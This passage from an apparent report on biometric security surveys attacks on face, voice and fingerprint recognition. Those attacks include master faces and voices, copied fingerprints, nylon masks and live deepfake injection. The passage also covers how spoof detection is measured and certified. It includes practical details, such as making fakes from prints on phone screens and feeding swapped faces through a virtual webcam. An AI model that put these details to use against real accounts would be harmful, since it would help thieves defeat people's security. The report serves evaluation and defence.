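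Both groups had drawn much of the data for making their master faces from one of the databases, and the faces did no better there. The change of comparator therefore seems to explain the failure better than the change of people does. Terhörst and colleagues also objected on theoretical grounds that if many people's embeddings are so close that one face matches them all, these people may already match each other. Most of the master faces looked very old or very young, which would fit a comparator that was poor at telling people of those ages apart.

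Terhörst and colleagues then considered an ideal comparator that separates everyone perfectly. The number of people who fit into its embedding space grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, while the number whom one master face can match grows only polynomially, so with hundreds of dimensions it can match only a tiny share of them. This argument is weaker than the experiment because they solved the problem for 3 to 10 dimensions and extrapolated to 512, and because assuming perfect separation rules out the crowding that master faces are supposed to exploit.

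The experiment also left open whether each of the six newer comparators has master faces of its own, because no one tried to make them. It showed that the old master faces do not carry over to the newer comparators, which is good news if an attacker cannot find out which comparator a system uses. The paper suggests that a comparator might be vulnerable only to faces made specifically for it.

### Master voices

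Marras, Korus and colleagues (2022), in *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification*, tested an attack on both the voice comparator it targeted and others. They altered recordings of ordinary speakers so that their embeddings moved closer, on average, to those of 1,000 people. They tested the recordings before and after the alteration on a different 1,000 people, each enrolled with ten recordings, at an FAR of 1%. Before the alteration, a woman's recording matched 2.4% of the women on average, and a man's matched 0.4% of the men. Afterwards, the averages were 69% and 38%.

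The changes added a faint hiss but did not alter the words or the apparent speaker. Marras and colleagues also tried a second method, adjusting the voice itself with a voice-cloning program. The table gives the share of women matched when the researchers targeted a comparator called VGGVox and then tested the same samples on three others. The hiss was stronger in this test than in the one above.

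| Sample | VGGVox (target) | ResNet 50 | Thin ResNet | x-vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recording | 4.7% | 2.5% | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| Same recording with added hiss | 89.6% | 2.7% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Ordinary cloned voice | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Adjusted cloned voice | 27.4% | 10.8% | 14.1% | 16.8% |

The hiss exploited peculiarities of one network and was nearly useless against the others. The adjusted voices were less effective than the hiss against the target comparator but worked to some extent against all four, which suggests that some voices really are closer to many others. They were much less effective for men, matching 8.7% of them with the target comparator. When Marras and colleagues targeted the x-vector comparator instead, the adjusted voices matched 72.5% of women with it but few with the other three.

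They could not explain why women were more vulnerable. They thought the imbalance among the training speakers, 64% of whom were men, was too slight to be a likely cause. An attacker could still have used sex, a visible characteristic, to pick out the lambs.

The attack also has to work when a loudspeaker plays it into a microphone, which Marras and colleagues only simulated. Simulated playback cut the hiss's success rate against VGGVox from 89.6% to 9.3%. When they included simulated playback in the optimisation, the rate rose to 39.2%.

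None of these experiments on prints, faces or voices used a comparator from 2025 or 2026. The comparators in the master-voice study were weak by current standards. Their EERs were 9% to 12% on single clips of about two and a half seconds, many times the EER of the speaker network that Borodin and colleagues published in 2026. An FAR of 1% is also a hundred times what NIST now allows. A master voice from 2022 would probably fail against a current system, as the old master faces did against newer comparators. It is harder to predict whether a voice made for a current comparator would fail, because a lower FAR does not by itself limit the WAP. Marras and colleagues expect that a voice-conversion program could apply the adjusted voices to live speech, which would make them easier for an attacker to use than the hiss.

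A system could defend against even unfamiliar master voices by comparing each new sample with a background group of unrelated people as well as with the claimed customer. A genuine caller should match her own reference and hardly anyone else's, so a sample that matches much of the background group is suspicious even if it fits the claimed customer perfectly.

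## How attacks and defences are measured

A laboratory measures how often a thief with a recording of a customer would get into her account by playing recordings to the system and counting how many it accepts. It also has to choose which fakes to test, and to count the genuine customers whom a stricter defence rejects.

### Three kinds of trial

Hadid and colleagues set out a method for such tests that grew out of TABULA RASA, a European research project on spoofing. The method uses three kinds of trial, or attempt to be accepted: genuine users claiming their own identity, zero-effort impostors, and spoofs. The system should accept only the genuine users.

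The ordinary accuracy test, which Hadid and colleagues call the licit scenario, uses genuine users and zero-effort impostors to measure the false rejection rate (FRR) and the false acceptance rate (FAR). The spoofing scenario replaces the impostors with spoofs and keeps everything else the same, including the threshold. The spoof false acceptance rate (SFAR) is the share of spoofs the system accepts. The gap between the SFAR and the FAR measures how much an attacker gains by copying the victim's trait. In one illustration, with an FRR of about 6%, the FAR is below 10% but the SFAR is above 60%.

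A spoof detector changes all these rates, so Hadid and colleagues call for four measurements.

| Spoof detector | Who attacks | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Zero-effort impostors | Ordinary accuracy |
| Off | Spoofers | Vulnerability without a defence |
| On | Spoofers | Vulnerability that remains |
| On | Zero-effort impostors | Ordinary accuracy with the defence running |

The last test measures how many honest users the detector turns away on a day without attacks. A vendor might want to skip it, but it matters because most users are honest.

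Hadid and colleagues tried the method on a face system. The attackers held printed photos in front of a laptop's webcam, or showed it photos and videos on a phone or tablet. The spoof detector examined skin texture. With the comparator set to an FRR of 1%, the system accepted about 80% of the spoofs without the detector and just over 5% with it. For this result, they had set the detector to reject between 1% and 5% of genuine samples, and they judged 5% a sensible compromise. The 1% FRR evidently excludes those rejections, since a system cannot reject fewer genuine users than its detector does.

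The test was small, with 400 attack videos and 80 genuine ones, which works out to 20 people, so 5% of the genuine videos is four. Hadid and colleagues' account of a stricter setting is also hard to follow. They write that almost no spoofs got past a detector that rejected 10% of genuine samples, but also that the share of spoofs accepted rose to about 20%.

The project found the same general pattern for other traits, including voices, fingerprints, irises and gait. Every system without a suitable detector was vulnerable. Gait was harder to spoof than fingerprints, even though fingerprint recognition is usually more accurate when nobody attacks. A buyer who ranked the two by EER would therefore pick the one that is easier to spoof.

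### A separate rate for each kind of fake

Laboratories now mostly use the terms of ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing spoof detection, whose current edition is from ISO (2023). It defines two error rates for the detector and one for the whole system:

- The attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) is the share of attacks with one kind of fake that the detector classifies as bona fide.
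- The bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) is the share of bona fide samples that the detector classifies as attacks.
- The impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR) is the share of impostor attacks with one kind of fake that the whole system accepts. It is the SFAR of the whole system, measured for one kind of fake at a time.

If an attacker has to pass both the detector and the comparator, a low APCER guarantees a low IAPAR, but IAPAR can be low even when APCER is high. Suppose the detector passes 20% of cloned voices, and the comparator on its own would accept 50% of them. If the two err independently, the system accepts 10% of the clones. If the clones that pass the detector are also the ones that sound most like the customer, the system could accept all 20%. IAPAR therefore has to be measured by testing the whole system.

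ISO counts fakes as one kind if they are made by the same method from different people's traits. For example, fake fingerprints made from the same material in the same way are one kind, even if their ridge patterns differ. To show why the rates for each kind should be kept separate, ISO gives an example of two detectors that each face ten kinds of fake, 100 times per kind. The first catches every fake of nine kinds but none of the tenth, so it catches 90% overall. The second catches 85% of each kind. The first has the better average, but an attacker who discovers the tenth kind can get past it every time.

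Researchers often average the errors anyway, using the average classification error rate (ACER), which is the mean of APCER and BPCER. Schuckers, a biometrics researcher, uses it to chart the best results over the years in the LivDet fingerprint competitions. If both of ISO's detectors reject 4% of genuine samples, and APCER is averaged over all ten fakes, the first detector appears better despite its fatal gap, with an ACER of 7% against 9.5% for the second.

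An EER computed from all the fakes together has the same weakness. Suppose the first detector scores the tenth fake above all live samples, and the other nine kinds below almost all of them. At a threshold that rejects 10% of live samples, it accepts 10% of the fakes, so its EER is 10%, even though a real attacker would use only the tenth fake and would always succeed. The pooled acceptance rate also depends on how many times the laboratory tried each fake. If it had tried the tenth fake ten times instead of 100, that fake would add only about one percentage point to the rate.

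For attackers of a given ability, measured by a points system like the one for rating attacks, the standard therefore recommends reporting the worst case:

APCER for the ability level = maximum APCER over all kinds of fake within that level

The Czech edition, Informační systém Uvádění výrobků na trh's *ČSN ISO/IEC 30107-3* (2024), explains why the maximum success rate among the kinds of fake tested is the safer guide. A competent attacker will use the fake most likely to work, and may have one that the laboratory never tried. An attacker who picks a fake at random, or because it is easy to make, will do worse. However, using the maximum favours products that were tested less thoroughly. Adding more kinds of fake can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a product tested against three kinds may have a better figure than one tested against thirty.

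A report that merges APCER and BPCER into one figure does not conform to the standard. For whole systems, however, the standard requires a sum, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate (RIAPAR), which is IAPAR plus FRR, because an operator can push the IAPAR to zero just by raising the comparator's threshold. In the standard's example, one setting has an IAPAR of 0% and an FRR of 65%, for a sum of 65%, and another has an IAPAR of 41% and an FRR of 1%, for a sum of 42%. The sum penalises the first setting for rejecting most genuine attempts, but it gives a rejected customer the same weight as an accepted impostor, and few banks would consider the two equally bad.

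### Weighing the errors by their cost

A detection cost function replaces this equal weighting with explicit assumptions. Let π be the share of spoofs that the operator expects, *C*ᵣ the cost of rejecting a bona fide sample, and *C*ₐ the cost of accepting a spoof. The expected cost per sample is

*C*ᵣ × (1 − π) × share of bona fide samples rejected + *C*ₐ × π × share of spoofs accepted

Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe a competition in detecting fake speech that used such a function. They assumed that 5% of samples are spoofs and that accepting a spoof costs ten times as much as rejecting a bona fide sample. The weights are then 0.95 and 0.5. Dividing by 0.5, the cost of accepting everything, gives

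DCF = 1.9 × share of bona fide samples rejected + share of spoofs accepted

A detector that accepts everything costs exactly 1, so any detector with a cost of 1 or more is no better than none.

This function covers only the spoof detector. For a whole system, Wang and colleagues used the architecture-agnostic detection cost function (a-DCF), which has a term for each kind of trial. They assumed 94.05% genuine users, 0.95% zero-effort impostors and 5% spoofs, and again made a false acceptance ten times as costly as a false rejection. The two false-acceptance terms have weights of 10 × 0.0095 = 0.095 and 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. Dividing everything by their sum, 0.595, gives

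a-DCF = 1.58 × FRR + 0.16 × FAR + 0.84 × SFAR

The bank might use it to decide whether to add a spoof detector. The error rates here are invented.

| System | FRR | FAR | SFAR | a-DCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator alone | 5% | 1% | 60% | 0.58 |
| Comparator with spoof detector | 8% | 1% | 5% | 0.17 |

The detector rejects three more genuine customers in every hundred, which adds about 0.05 to the cost, but it saves 0.46 by stopping spoofs. This result assumes that one call in 20 is a spoof. If fewer than about one call in 190 were, the detector would add more to the cost than it saved. The ratio of costs matters as much. If a successful theft were 1,000 times as bad as a rejected customer, rather than ten times, the detector would be worth having even if only one call in 18,000 were a spoof. Unlike the error rates, which are measured, the weights are judgements about a particular bank,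 so a bank should not take them from a competition.

The a-DCF needs only a final score for each trial, so it works for any design. An older measure, the tandem detection cost function (t-DCF), applies to systems with a separate comparator and spoof detector, where a caller must pass both. To calculate the t-DCF, the ASVspoof 5 organisers combined their own comparator with each entrant's detector. Differences in the results therefore come from the detectors, which is useful for research but does not predict how a detector would perform with a different comparator. The tandem equal error rate (t-EER) requires no costs. It is the error rate at the one pair of comparator and detector thresholds where the FRR, FAR and SFAR are equal.

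The choice between these measures can change which system looks best. Among the entries trained with outside data, the one ranked sixth by a-DCF had the lowest reported t-DCF. All these measures average over the fakes in the test, so a system can score well even if one kind of fake always fools it.

### A threshold chosen in advance

Wang and colleagues ranked spoof detectors by their minimum cost, the cost at the best possible threshold. Finding that threshold requires knowing which samples were spoofs, but a bank has to choose its threshold before the attacks happen.

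The bank can do so without trial and error if the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that each score can be read as Λ, the sample's log-likelihood under natural speech minus its log-likelihood under attack. Accepting a sample is then worthwhile whenever Λ is above −log(1.9), about −0.64, because below that the expected loss from accepting a spoof exceeds the expected loss from rejecting a customer.

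The best entry among detectors trained with outside data had a minimum cost of 0.075. At the preset threshold of −0.64, its actual cost was 1.0, the same as having no detector, because its scores all lay between 0 and 1 and every sample, live or fake, was therefore above the threshold. The third-best entry had a slightly higher minimum cost of 0.094, but its actual cost was 0.14.

The winner could still separate spoofs from genuine speech, but its scores were poorly calibrated. The organisers encouraged calibrated scores but did not require them, and they ranked entries by a measure that ignores calibration. A developer can often correct such scores by rescaling them using a separate set of labelled samples, which leaves their order and the minimum cost unchanged. Without this correction, a bank that chose the winner from the ranking alone and used the theoretically correct threshold would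 have accepted every spoof.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification via a Three-Class Formulation and LLR*, still report the minimum a-DCF with the weights from ASVspoof 5, and note that this metric ignores calibration. Their system keeps separate scores for genuine users, impostors and spoofs, so an operator who expects fewer spoofs can lower the assumed spoof rate without retraining, though this adjustment relies on well-calibrated scores.

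### Most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose the bank's detector catches 95% of spoofs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls, and that one call in 1,000 is a spoof. In 100,000 calls, the detector flags 95 of the 100 spoofs and 999 of the 99,900 genuine calls. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

In a competition, far more of the same detector's alarms would be correct. About 80% of the samples in the ASVspoof 5 spoof-detection test were spoofs, and with that mix more than 99% of its alarms would be correct. Its APCER and BPCER would not change, because APCER is calculated only from spoofs and BPCER only from bona fide samples. The share of correct alarms depends on how common attacks are, which a laboratory does not know and a bank can only estimate, because it never discovers some of the spoofs it accepts.

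For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one genuine call in 1,000 while still catching 95% of spoofs. If it can't do this, the bank should respond to an alarm with a step that honest customers can easily tolerate, such as another security question, rather than freezing the account.

### NIST's test of face spoof detectors

For *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), NIST tested 82 prototype detectors from 45 developers on the same stored images. The test set had about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attack images. NIST disclosed only the kinds of attack that several developers could detect well. The detectors worked from the picture alone, without depth cameras, special lighting or instructions to the user.

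For each kind of fake, Ngan and colleagues set every detector's threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images, then counted the fakes it missed. The table gives the best result for impersonation attacks with still images and the result of one strong detector from the company ID R&D.

| Kind of fake | Images | Missed by the best detector | Missed by ID R&D's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
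| Printed or displayed photo | 1,417 | 0% | 0% |
| Same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 2% |
| Undisclosed (type 1) | 1,119 | 7% | 10% |
| Undisclosed (type 4) | 619 | 13% | 42% |
| Undisclosed (type 7) | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% |

The results in the third column come from several companies' detectors, and no single detector achieved them all. ID R&D's detector was the best or joint best on photos, but missed 42% of the fakes of two other kinds. Its miss rate averages about 16% across the six kinds, but about 25% across all the images, because type 7 makes up almost half of them. An attacker who knew which fake to use would go undetected 42% of the time.

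Stricter thresholds caught more fakes but also flagged more genuine images. To miss only 1% of the type 4 fakes, even the best detector had to wrongly flag 20% of genuine images. Combining the scores of four good detectors worked better than using the best single detector on every impersonation attack, which suggests that the detectors made partly different mistakes.

The zoomed images cut out the edge of the photo or tablet and the hands that held it. All the detectors did worse on these images, some much worse, so they had probably been using the edges and hands as clues. An attacker can remove those clues by holding the picture closer to the camera.

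NIST measured only spoof detection, not whether a comparator would have matched the fakes to their victims. Like the ISO standard, the evaluation left out injection attacks. According to Biometric Update's *IAD procurement testing and deployment criteria clarified by expert panel*, the analyst Alan Goode thinks fraudsters have turned to injection partly because presentation attack detection has become effective. Goode's firm co-publishes a buyer's guide to injection defences, so he has a stake in the subject, but the explanation is plausible.

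### What a certificate certifies

Certification schemes use these rates to pass or fail products. The FIDO Alliance's early limits were loose. Under a 2018 rule, its laboratories tested each product against six simple kinds of fake and four more elaborate ones. The success rate had to be below 20% for five of the six and three of the four, and below 50% for the rest, so a product could pass even if two kinds of fake each worked almost half the time.

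According to the revision history in FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.0* (2024), the limit fell to 7% in 2020, and since 2021 there have been two levels, which limit the IAPAR to 15% and 7%. FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements v4.1* (2025) includes spoof tests for voices and a separate programme for checking identity remotely by face.

Even 7% is 700 times the FAR of 0.01% that the Alliance allows for its highest certificate. The 7% applies only to attackers who already have a good copy of the victim's trait, which makes the gap less alarming, but with five independent tries such an attacker would get in about 30% of the time.

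Many products do far better than the limit. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports an IAPAR below 1% in 2,100 transactions for a fingerprint sensor. A certificate from the FIDO Alliance (2024) for iProov's face verification gives an IAPAR of 0.00% and an FRR of 0.14%. In NIST's test a year earlier, one of iProov's prototypes had missed 16% of the type 1 fakes. The two results are compatible because the certificate covers a complete product, including its comparator, and the laboratory may have used different fakes. A spoof-detection rate therefore means little without a description of the test.

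A rate of 0.00% also depends on the number of attempts. iBeta's *ISO PAD and FIDO Comparison* (2022) describes the laboratory's own second-level test, with five kinds of fake, up to $300 of materials for each, and 750 presentations, or 150 per kind. If a fake really works 2% of the time, the chance that it fails in all 150 independent tries is

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

So a laboratory that sees no successes can be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 2%, but not that it is zero. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate after *n* independent failures is about 3/*n*. NIST's result for silicone masks needs the same caution. Ngan and colleagues give the best detector's miss rate as "0 ± 0" because they estimated the uncertainty by resampling the results, and resampling 207 detected masks never produces a missed one. The rule of thumb gives an upper limit of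 about 1.4%.

Tries in a laboratory are rarely independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than a calculation that assumes independence would give. iBeta's test presents one kind of fake 150 times, 15 times for each of ten subjects. In the extreme case, a fake of a given person either always works or always fails. The 150 tries then give only ten independent results, and the test has about a 6% chance of missing a kind of fake that works for a quarter of all people.

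iBeta allows successes in up to 1% of presentations. If a laboratory applied that limit to all 750 together, a product could pass with seven successes, even if all seven came from the same kind of fake. That fake would then have worked in almost 5% of its tries.

Presenting the same fakes more times reduces the statistical uncertainty, but provides no information about other fakes. ISO estimates that current materials allow tens of thousands of kinds of fake fingerprint, and warns that results for one set do not apply to another. A more skilled tester may also get a higher success rate with fakes made from the same recipe.

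Evaluators working under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, deal with this by searching for weaknesses as well as counting errors. They first check that the detector performs well against a standard set of fakes, then try to build a fake that beats it, within a fixed limit on skill and effort. A fake that succeeds repeatedly is called a "golden fake" in the standard, and finding one is enough to fail the product, however low its error rates in the first stage.

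## How fingerprints and faces are faked, and how the fakes are detected

The bank's customer might open her banking app with her fingerprint or face instead of her voice. A thief who has her phone then needs a record of that trait, such as a print on a glass or a photograph, and a copy made from it with the properties that the phone's sensor measures. A spoof detector can look for the flaws that copying usually leaves, or for signs that the sample came from a living body. If the thief wears the copy on his own finger or face, the sample can show both flaws and signs of life.

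### Getting hold of a fingerprint

Researchers usually make fake fingers for tests by having volunteers press a finger into a soft material and then casting a copy from the mould. Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Fingerprint Liveness Detection (LivDet) competition series*, call this the worst case because it produces high-quality fakes, but they think it unlikely in practice because the victim would have to cooperate. A thief more often has to copy a print the victim left on a smooth surface. This takes time and skill, and developing the print can destroy it, so the thief may get only one chance per print.

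A stolen phone is a good place to find its owner's fingerprints. In 2013, when Apple released its first phone with a fingerprint sensor, Dirk Engling of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told DW's *Fingerprint gimmick* (2013) that leaving prints on the touchscreen was much like sticking a note with the PIN to the back of the phone. Later evidence supports him. Micheletto and colleagues report that in a 2013 competition, fakes made from left-behind prints were less effective than those made with the owner's help. By 2021, fakes made from photographs of prints on phone screens were about as effective as those made with the owner's help, and sometimes more so.

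The thief also has to copy the right finger, because many people enrol only one. Anyone with access to data from a border checkpoint that records all ten fingers does not have this problem.

### What the sensor measures

A fake finger has to resemble a real one only in the properties that the sensor measures. Optical sensors measure how ridges and valleys reflect light, capacitive sensors measure an electrical difference between them, and ultrasonic sensors measure echoes. Matsumoto, in *Gummy and Conductive Silicone Rubber Fingers*, summarises two experiments published in 2002. In the first, he and his colleagues presented gelatine fingers to 11 devices with optical or capacitive sensors, and all 11 accepted them at "extremely high rates", though the summary gives no figures. In the second, they used electrically conductive rubber, which contained enough carbon to make it black. Nine of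 the devices accepted these fingers at similarly high rates, and the other two were optical devices that seemed to check colour. A human guard would have noticed the black rubber immediately, but the nine devices evidently measured nothing that distinguished it from skin.

Apple's 2013 fingerprint sensor had a reputation for being much harder to fool. Soon after its release, the Chaos Computer Club (2013) unlocked an iPhone 5s with a fake made from a photographed print. The hacker who did it, known as Starbug, said that the sensor just had a higher resolution than earlier ones, so the fake needed a higher resolution too. The club's first method was somewhat unreliable because the copied ridges were too shallow, so it switched to another. The club published a video showing that the attack was possible, but did not report how often it worked.

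In *Phone, computer fingerprint scanners can be defeated with 3-D printing* (2020), Rascagneres and Ventura of Cisco Talos, a security research group, made fake fingerprints from a finger, from the image recorded by a fingerprint reader, and from a print on glass. They tried their best fakes 20 times on each device and report an average success rate of about 80%.

That average seems to include only the devices that a fake unlocked at least once. Fakes unlocked a MacBook Pro in 95% of tries, but never unlocked five Windows laptops, two encrypted USB drives and one Samsung phone. The Samsung phone also rejected real fingers more often than the other devices did. The devices that never unlocked might still be vulnerable, since a fake that works on 14% of tries has about a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row.

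Rascagneres and Ventura think the laptops resisted the fake because Windows compares the prints itself on every brand of laptop. If they are right, the fake may have failed because it was not a close enough match, rather than because a spoof detector caught it. The same fake opened the MacBook, so it was at least a fairly good copy.

The attack also took months and more than 50 moulds, because a copy that was 1% too large or too small did not work. The researchers concluded that fingerprints protect an ordinary person who loses a phone, but not someone targeted by a well-funded attacker.

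Different limits on attempts made some phones much easier to unlock than others. Apple's phone required the PIN after five failures. Samsung's allowed 50 tries in total, with pauses, and an Honor phone was still accepting tries after 70. If a fake works once in 20 tries on average, and the tries are independent, it has a 23% chance of unlocking the Apple phone and a 92% chance of unlocking the Samsung.

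### A living finger under a false print

Many early proposals for detecting fake fingers added a sensor that checks for signs of life. *A comprehensive survey of fingerprint presentation attack detection* (2021) describes devices that measure temperature, smell, blood oxygen, or blood pressure. Each has to accept the normal variation among living people. Skin is normally between 26 and 37 °C, but a person with poor circulation on a winter morning may fall outside this range, and widening the range lets in more fakes. An experimental smell sensor had an equal error rate of about 7.5%. It reacted in much the same way to skin and to gelatine, the material that had fooled every device Matsumoto tested.

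A more basic difficulty is that the signs of life a sensor detects can come from an attacker wearing a copy of the victim's fingerprint. Rascagneres and Ventura found that a thin film conducts well enough for a capacitive sensor when there is a real finger behind it. According to the survey, an attacker wearing a false print can likewise pass a blood-pressure test, because the device measures his own blood pressure.

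A dead person's finger has no pulse, but its ridges are the originals, so it carries no trace of copying. To catch both this finger and the film, a detector has to check for life and for traces of copying, because the film passes the first check and the dead finger passes the second.

Optical coherence tomography, which uses light to image the skin to a depth of about 3 mm, covers both cases better than the other methods. The survey describes experiments in which it showed the false layer and the real fingerprint underneath, and others in which it mapped the sweat glands. If a thief wears a film, the scan therefore shows both the film and the thief's own print beneath it. However, extra sensors make a device more complex and expensive, so phones and door locks usually rely on the image from their ordinary fingerprint sensor.

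### Flaws in the ridges

Detectors that work from the ordinary image rely on small differences in texture. Micheletto and colleagues mention bubbles and altered ridge edges left by some materials as they set. In *Cascade Forgery Mining Network for Fingerprint Presentation Attack Detection*, Fei, Huang and colleagues (2026) say that most of the evidence is in the fine detail of the ridges. A live finger secretes sweat as it touches the sensor, while a fake may have burrs from its material or careless workmanship.

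A neural network trained on labelled images may look for sweat, which is a sign of life, burrs, which are a sign of copying, or both. Sweat has an advantage over a pulse because it has to come out through the ridges that the sensor reads. A film would normally cover the thief's pores, so his sweat should not help him pass the way his pulse does.

Fei and colleagues found that networks tend to rely on the parts of a print where the ridges are clearest. They had one of the strongest existing detectors classify prints using only the regions it had largely made little use of before. It was right 57% of the time. After they retrained the same network on such regions, it was right 85% of the time, which suggests that those regions contained useful evidence the original detector had missed.

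Fakes are also harder to detect among whole prints when the ridges are unclear. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of live fingers, the original detector caught 84% of the fakes among the prints with the clearest ridges but only 28% among those with the least clear. A thief might therefore do better with a slightly blurred copy, if the comparator still matched it to the victim. Fei and colleagues designed their network to analyse unclear regions more thoroughly, and it did better on these prints than earlier detectors.

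### The latest LivDet results

LivDet is a competition that tests fingerprint spoof detectors every two years. The University of Cagliari in Italy and Clarkson University in the United States started it in 2009. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2025) describes the ninth round. For the first time, the organisers supplied no training data, so entrants had to find their own. Three detectors competed on images from two ordinary touch scanners. The table gives the results for the best-balanced detector, from the company JIIOV Technology.

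| Scanner | Source of the copied print | Fakes missed by the spoof detector | Fakes accepted by the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermalog | Owner's help | 7.0% | 5.0% |
| Dermalog | Phone screen | 46.5% | 25.9% |
| Green Bit | Owner's help | 6.5% | 4.5% |
| Green Bit | Phone screen | 49.3% | 30.5% |

The detector missed almost half of the fakes made from prints on phone screens, which are the fakes a phone thief could most plausibly make. The comparator rejected some of the fakes that the detector missed, but the system as a whole still accepted more than a quarter of all those made from phone-screen prints. It also rejected 18% to 21% of genuine attempts, more than twice the 7% that the FIDO Alliance allows for its lowest certificate.

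The organisers used mostly different materials for the two kinds of fake, which could explain part of the gap. But they used one material for both. In a further test on selected Green Bit images of fakes in that material, JIIOV's detector missed 8% of those made with the owner's help and 58% of those made from prints on phone screens. So how the print was obtained also seems to matter. JIIOV had trained the detector partly on data from the 2021 and 2023 competitions, which both included fakes from phone screens, so the method was not new to it.

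The other two entries are less informative. The detector from UNIFESP, a Brazilian university, missed 16% of all fakes. Its whole system accepted 0.2% of them, but it also rejected 99.7% of genuine attempts. For Dermalog's own detector, Orrù and colleagues publish two incompatible sets of results. In one, it missed 98% of the fakes made with the owner's help, and in the other it missed 1% to 3% of them.

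Three entries are too few to represent the industry, and a company with a better detector may have had no reason to take part. Other detectors share JIIOV's weakness, though. *LivDet2023* (2023) had 17 entries, and on scanners the entrants did not know, fakes passed the detectors 40% of the time on average, compared with 15% on known scanners. The fakes on the unknown scanners were all made from phone-screen prints, while the known scanners were tested with a mixture of fakes.

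### Copying a face

A thief can usually get a picture of his victim's face without going near her. In *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) note that social media often supply one, and that most face recognition uses ordinary colour cameras because they are cheap and already built into phones and laptops. These cameras record flat pictures, so a printed photograph can give them much the same pattern of colours as the face itself. A tablet can also show a video of the victim blinking and turning her head.

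A flat picture doesn't fool a camera that measures depth, such as Face ID's, so the attacker needs something shaped like a face. This can be a mask, or his own face if he can make it look enough like the victim's. According to Biometric Update's *Tabula Rasa consortium gets EU funding to research biometric spoofing*, a contestant in a public spoofing challenge used make-up to get a face recognition system to accept the wearer as the victim. That system used flat images, but a face wearing make-up is also warm, moving and three-dimensional.

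Manasa and colleagues tested masks that take no skill to obtain. They ordered 28 from an online seller who prints a photograph of a face on stretchy nylon. Twenty-five people filmed themselves with an iPhone while wearing the masks over their faces, which gave 11,627 images. The researchers also photographed masks on mannequins and on the backs of people's heads, for a total of 51,218 attack images. For comparison, they filmed 100 people without masks.

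They then tried five published face spoof detectors, none of which had been trained on nylon masks. Each detector had four versions, trained on different combinations of older datasets. Averaged over the four versions, the detectors' equal error rates ranged from 2% to 17% for masks worn over the face. The worst detector's error rate had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across its versions, larger than its average, so its performance depended heavily on its training data. Three of the five detectors did worse when people wore the mask on the back of the head, where hair distorted the printed face in many different ways.

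These results are fairly encouraging for a defender who picks the right detector. However, the threshold was chosen after the test, which favors the detector, and the study didn't check whether the masks would have matched their victims. A photograph stretched over another person's nose and cheekbones may no longer look enough like the victim for a comparator to accept it.

### Texture, depth and infrared

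The researchers think blurring, stretching and a loss of fine texture made the masks detectable. These signs of copying resemble the cues that face spoof detectors have used from the start. Early detectors looked for the skin texture that a printed or displayed picture loses. Later ones also used unnatural highlights, motion blur, distorted colours and camera noise. Neural networks now learn such differences from examples, so engineers don't have to specify them, but it is harder to find out which ones a detector uses.

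Texture is a weak cue if the camera is poor or the copy is very good. Depth is more robust against photographs and screens, which are flat however good the image is, but a well-fitting mask has the depth of a real face. Infrared light adds evidence about the material. Ink that matches the colour of skin in visible light may not reflect infrared as skin does, and an ordinary screen emits very little infrared, so a face displayed on it barely shows up in an infrared image. A product can combine all these cues if it has the sensors, but an app that has to run on any customer's phone often has only the colour camera. Manasa and colleagues say the more capable cameras remain less common because of their cost and complexity.

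### Whose pulse?

A colour camera can also detect a heartbeat, using a technique called remote photoplethysmography. Each beat pushes blood into the skin of the face and changes its colour slightly, too little for a person to notice but enough for software to measure over several seconds of video. A printed photograph has no pulse, and a mask hides the wearer's skin, so checking for a pulse looked like a promising way to detect both.

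A replayed video of a living person can still show a pulse, although Manasa and colleagues describe the pulse as absent from replayed videos too. The original video records the changes in the person's skin colour, and whether they survive the replay depends on how much the compression, the screen and the second camera degrade them.

Live face swaps are a more serious form of the same problem. The thief films himself, and software replaces his face with the victim's while he moves and talks. If the app asks him to blink or turn his head, he does so and the false face follows. He can feed this video to the app through a virtual webcam. An app that receives only colour video has no depth or infrared data to check.

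Some researchers had hoped to detect such videos by checking for a pulse, which they assumed a generated face would lack. In *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!*, Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues (2025) found that recent deepfakes can have a realistic heartbeat. It comes from the person in the original video, whose slight changes in skin colour carry over to the false face along with his movements. A method that reproduces the original video accurately enough will tend to reproduce the pulse too, without anyone adding it deliberately.

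Detecting a pulse is therefore now very weak evidence that a face is genuine. A missing pulse is still some evidence of a fake, although bad light or heavy compression can hide a real one. Seibold and colleagues suggest examining how blood flow varies across the face instead of measuring a single heart rate, since the deepfakes they studied did not reproduce this variation realistically. This method would detect signs of copying rather than signs of life, and it may work only until face-swapping software reproduces the variation too.

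A thief using a swapped face and a thief wearing a fake fingerprint film both pass a test for life because they are alive. The detector must also check that the face or fingerprint belongs to the living person presenting it. Tomography does this for fingerprints by comparing the surface of the finger with what lies beneath.

### The more accurate trait can be easier to copy

TABULA RASA, the European project behind the challenge in which make-up succeeded, set out to compare many traits. A presentation by Idiap (2012), a Swiss research institute in the project, lists faces, irises, fingerprints, voices, gait, veins and the body's electrical signals. It proposes looking for signs of life or spoofing, adding special sensors, asking users to respond to a challenge, and finding recognition methods that are inherently hard to spoof. By 2013, according to its press release, the project had built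 detectors for signs such as blinking and perspiration and had passed five of its defences to companies.

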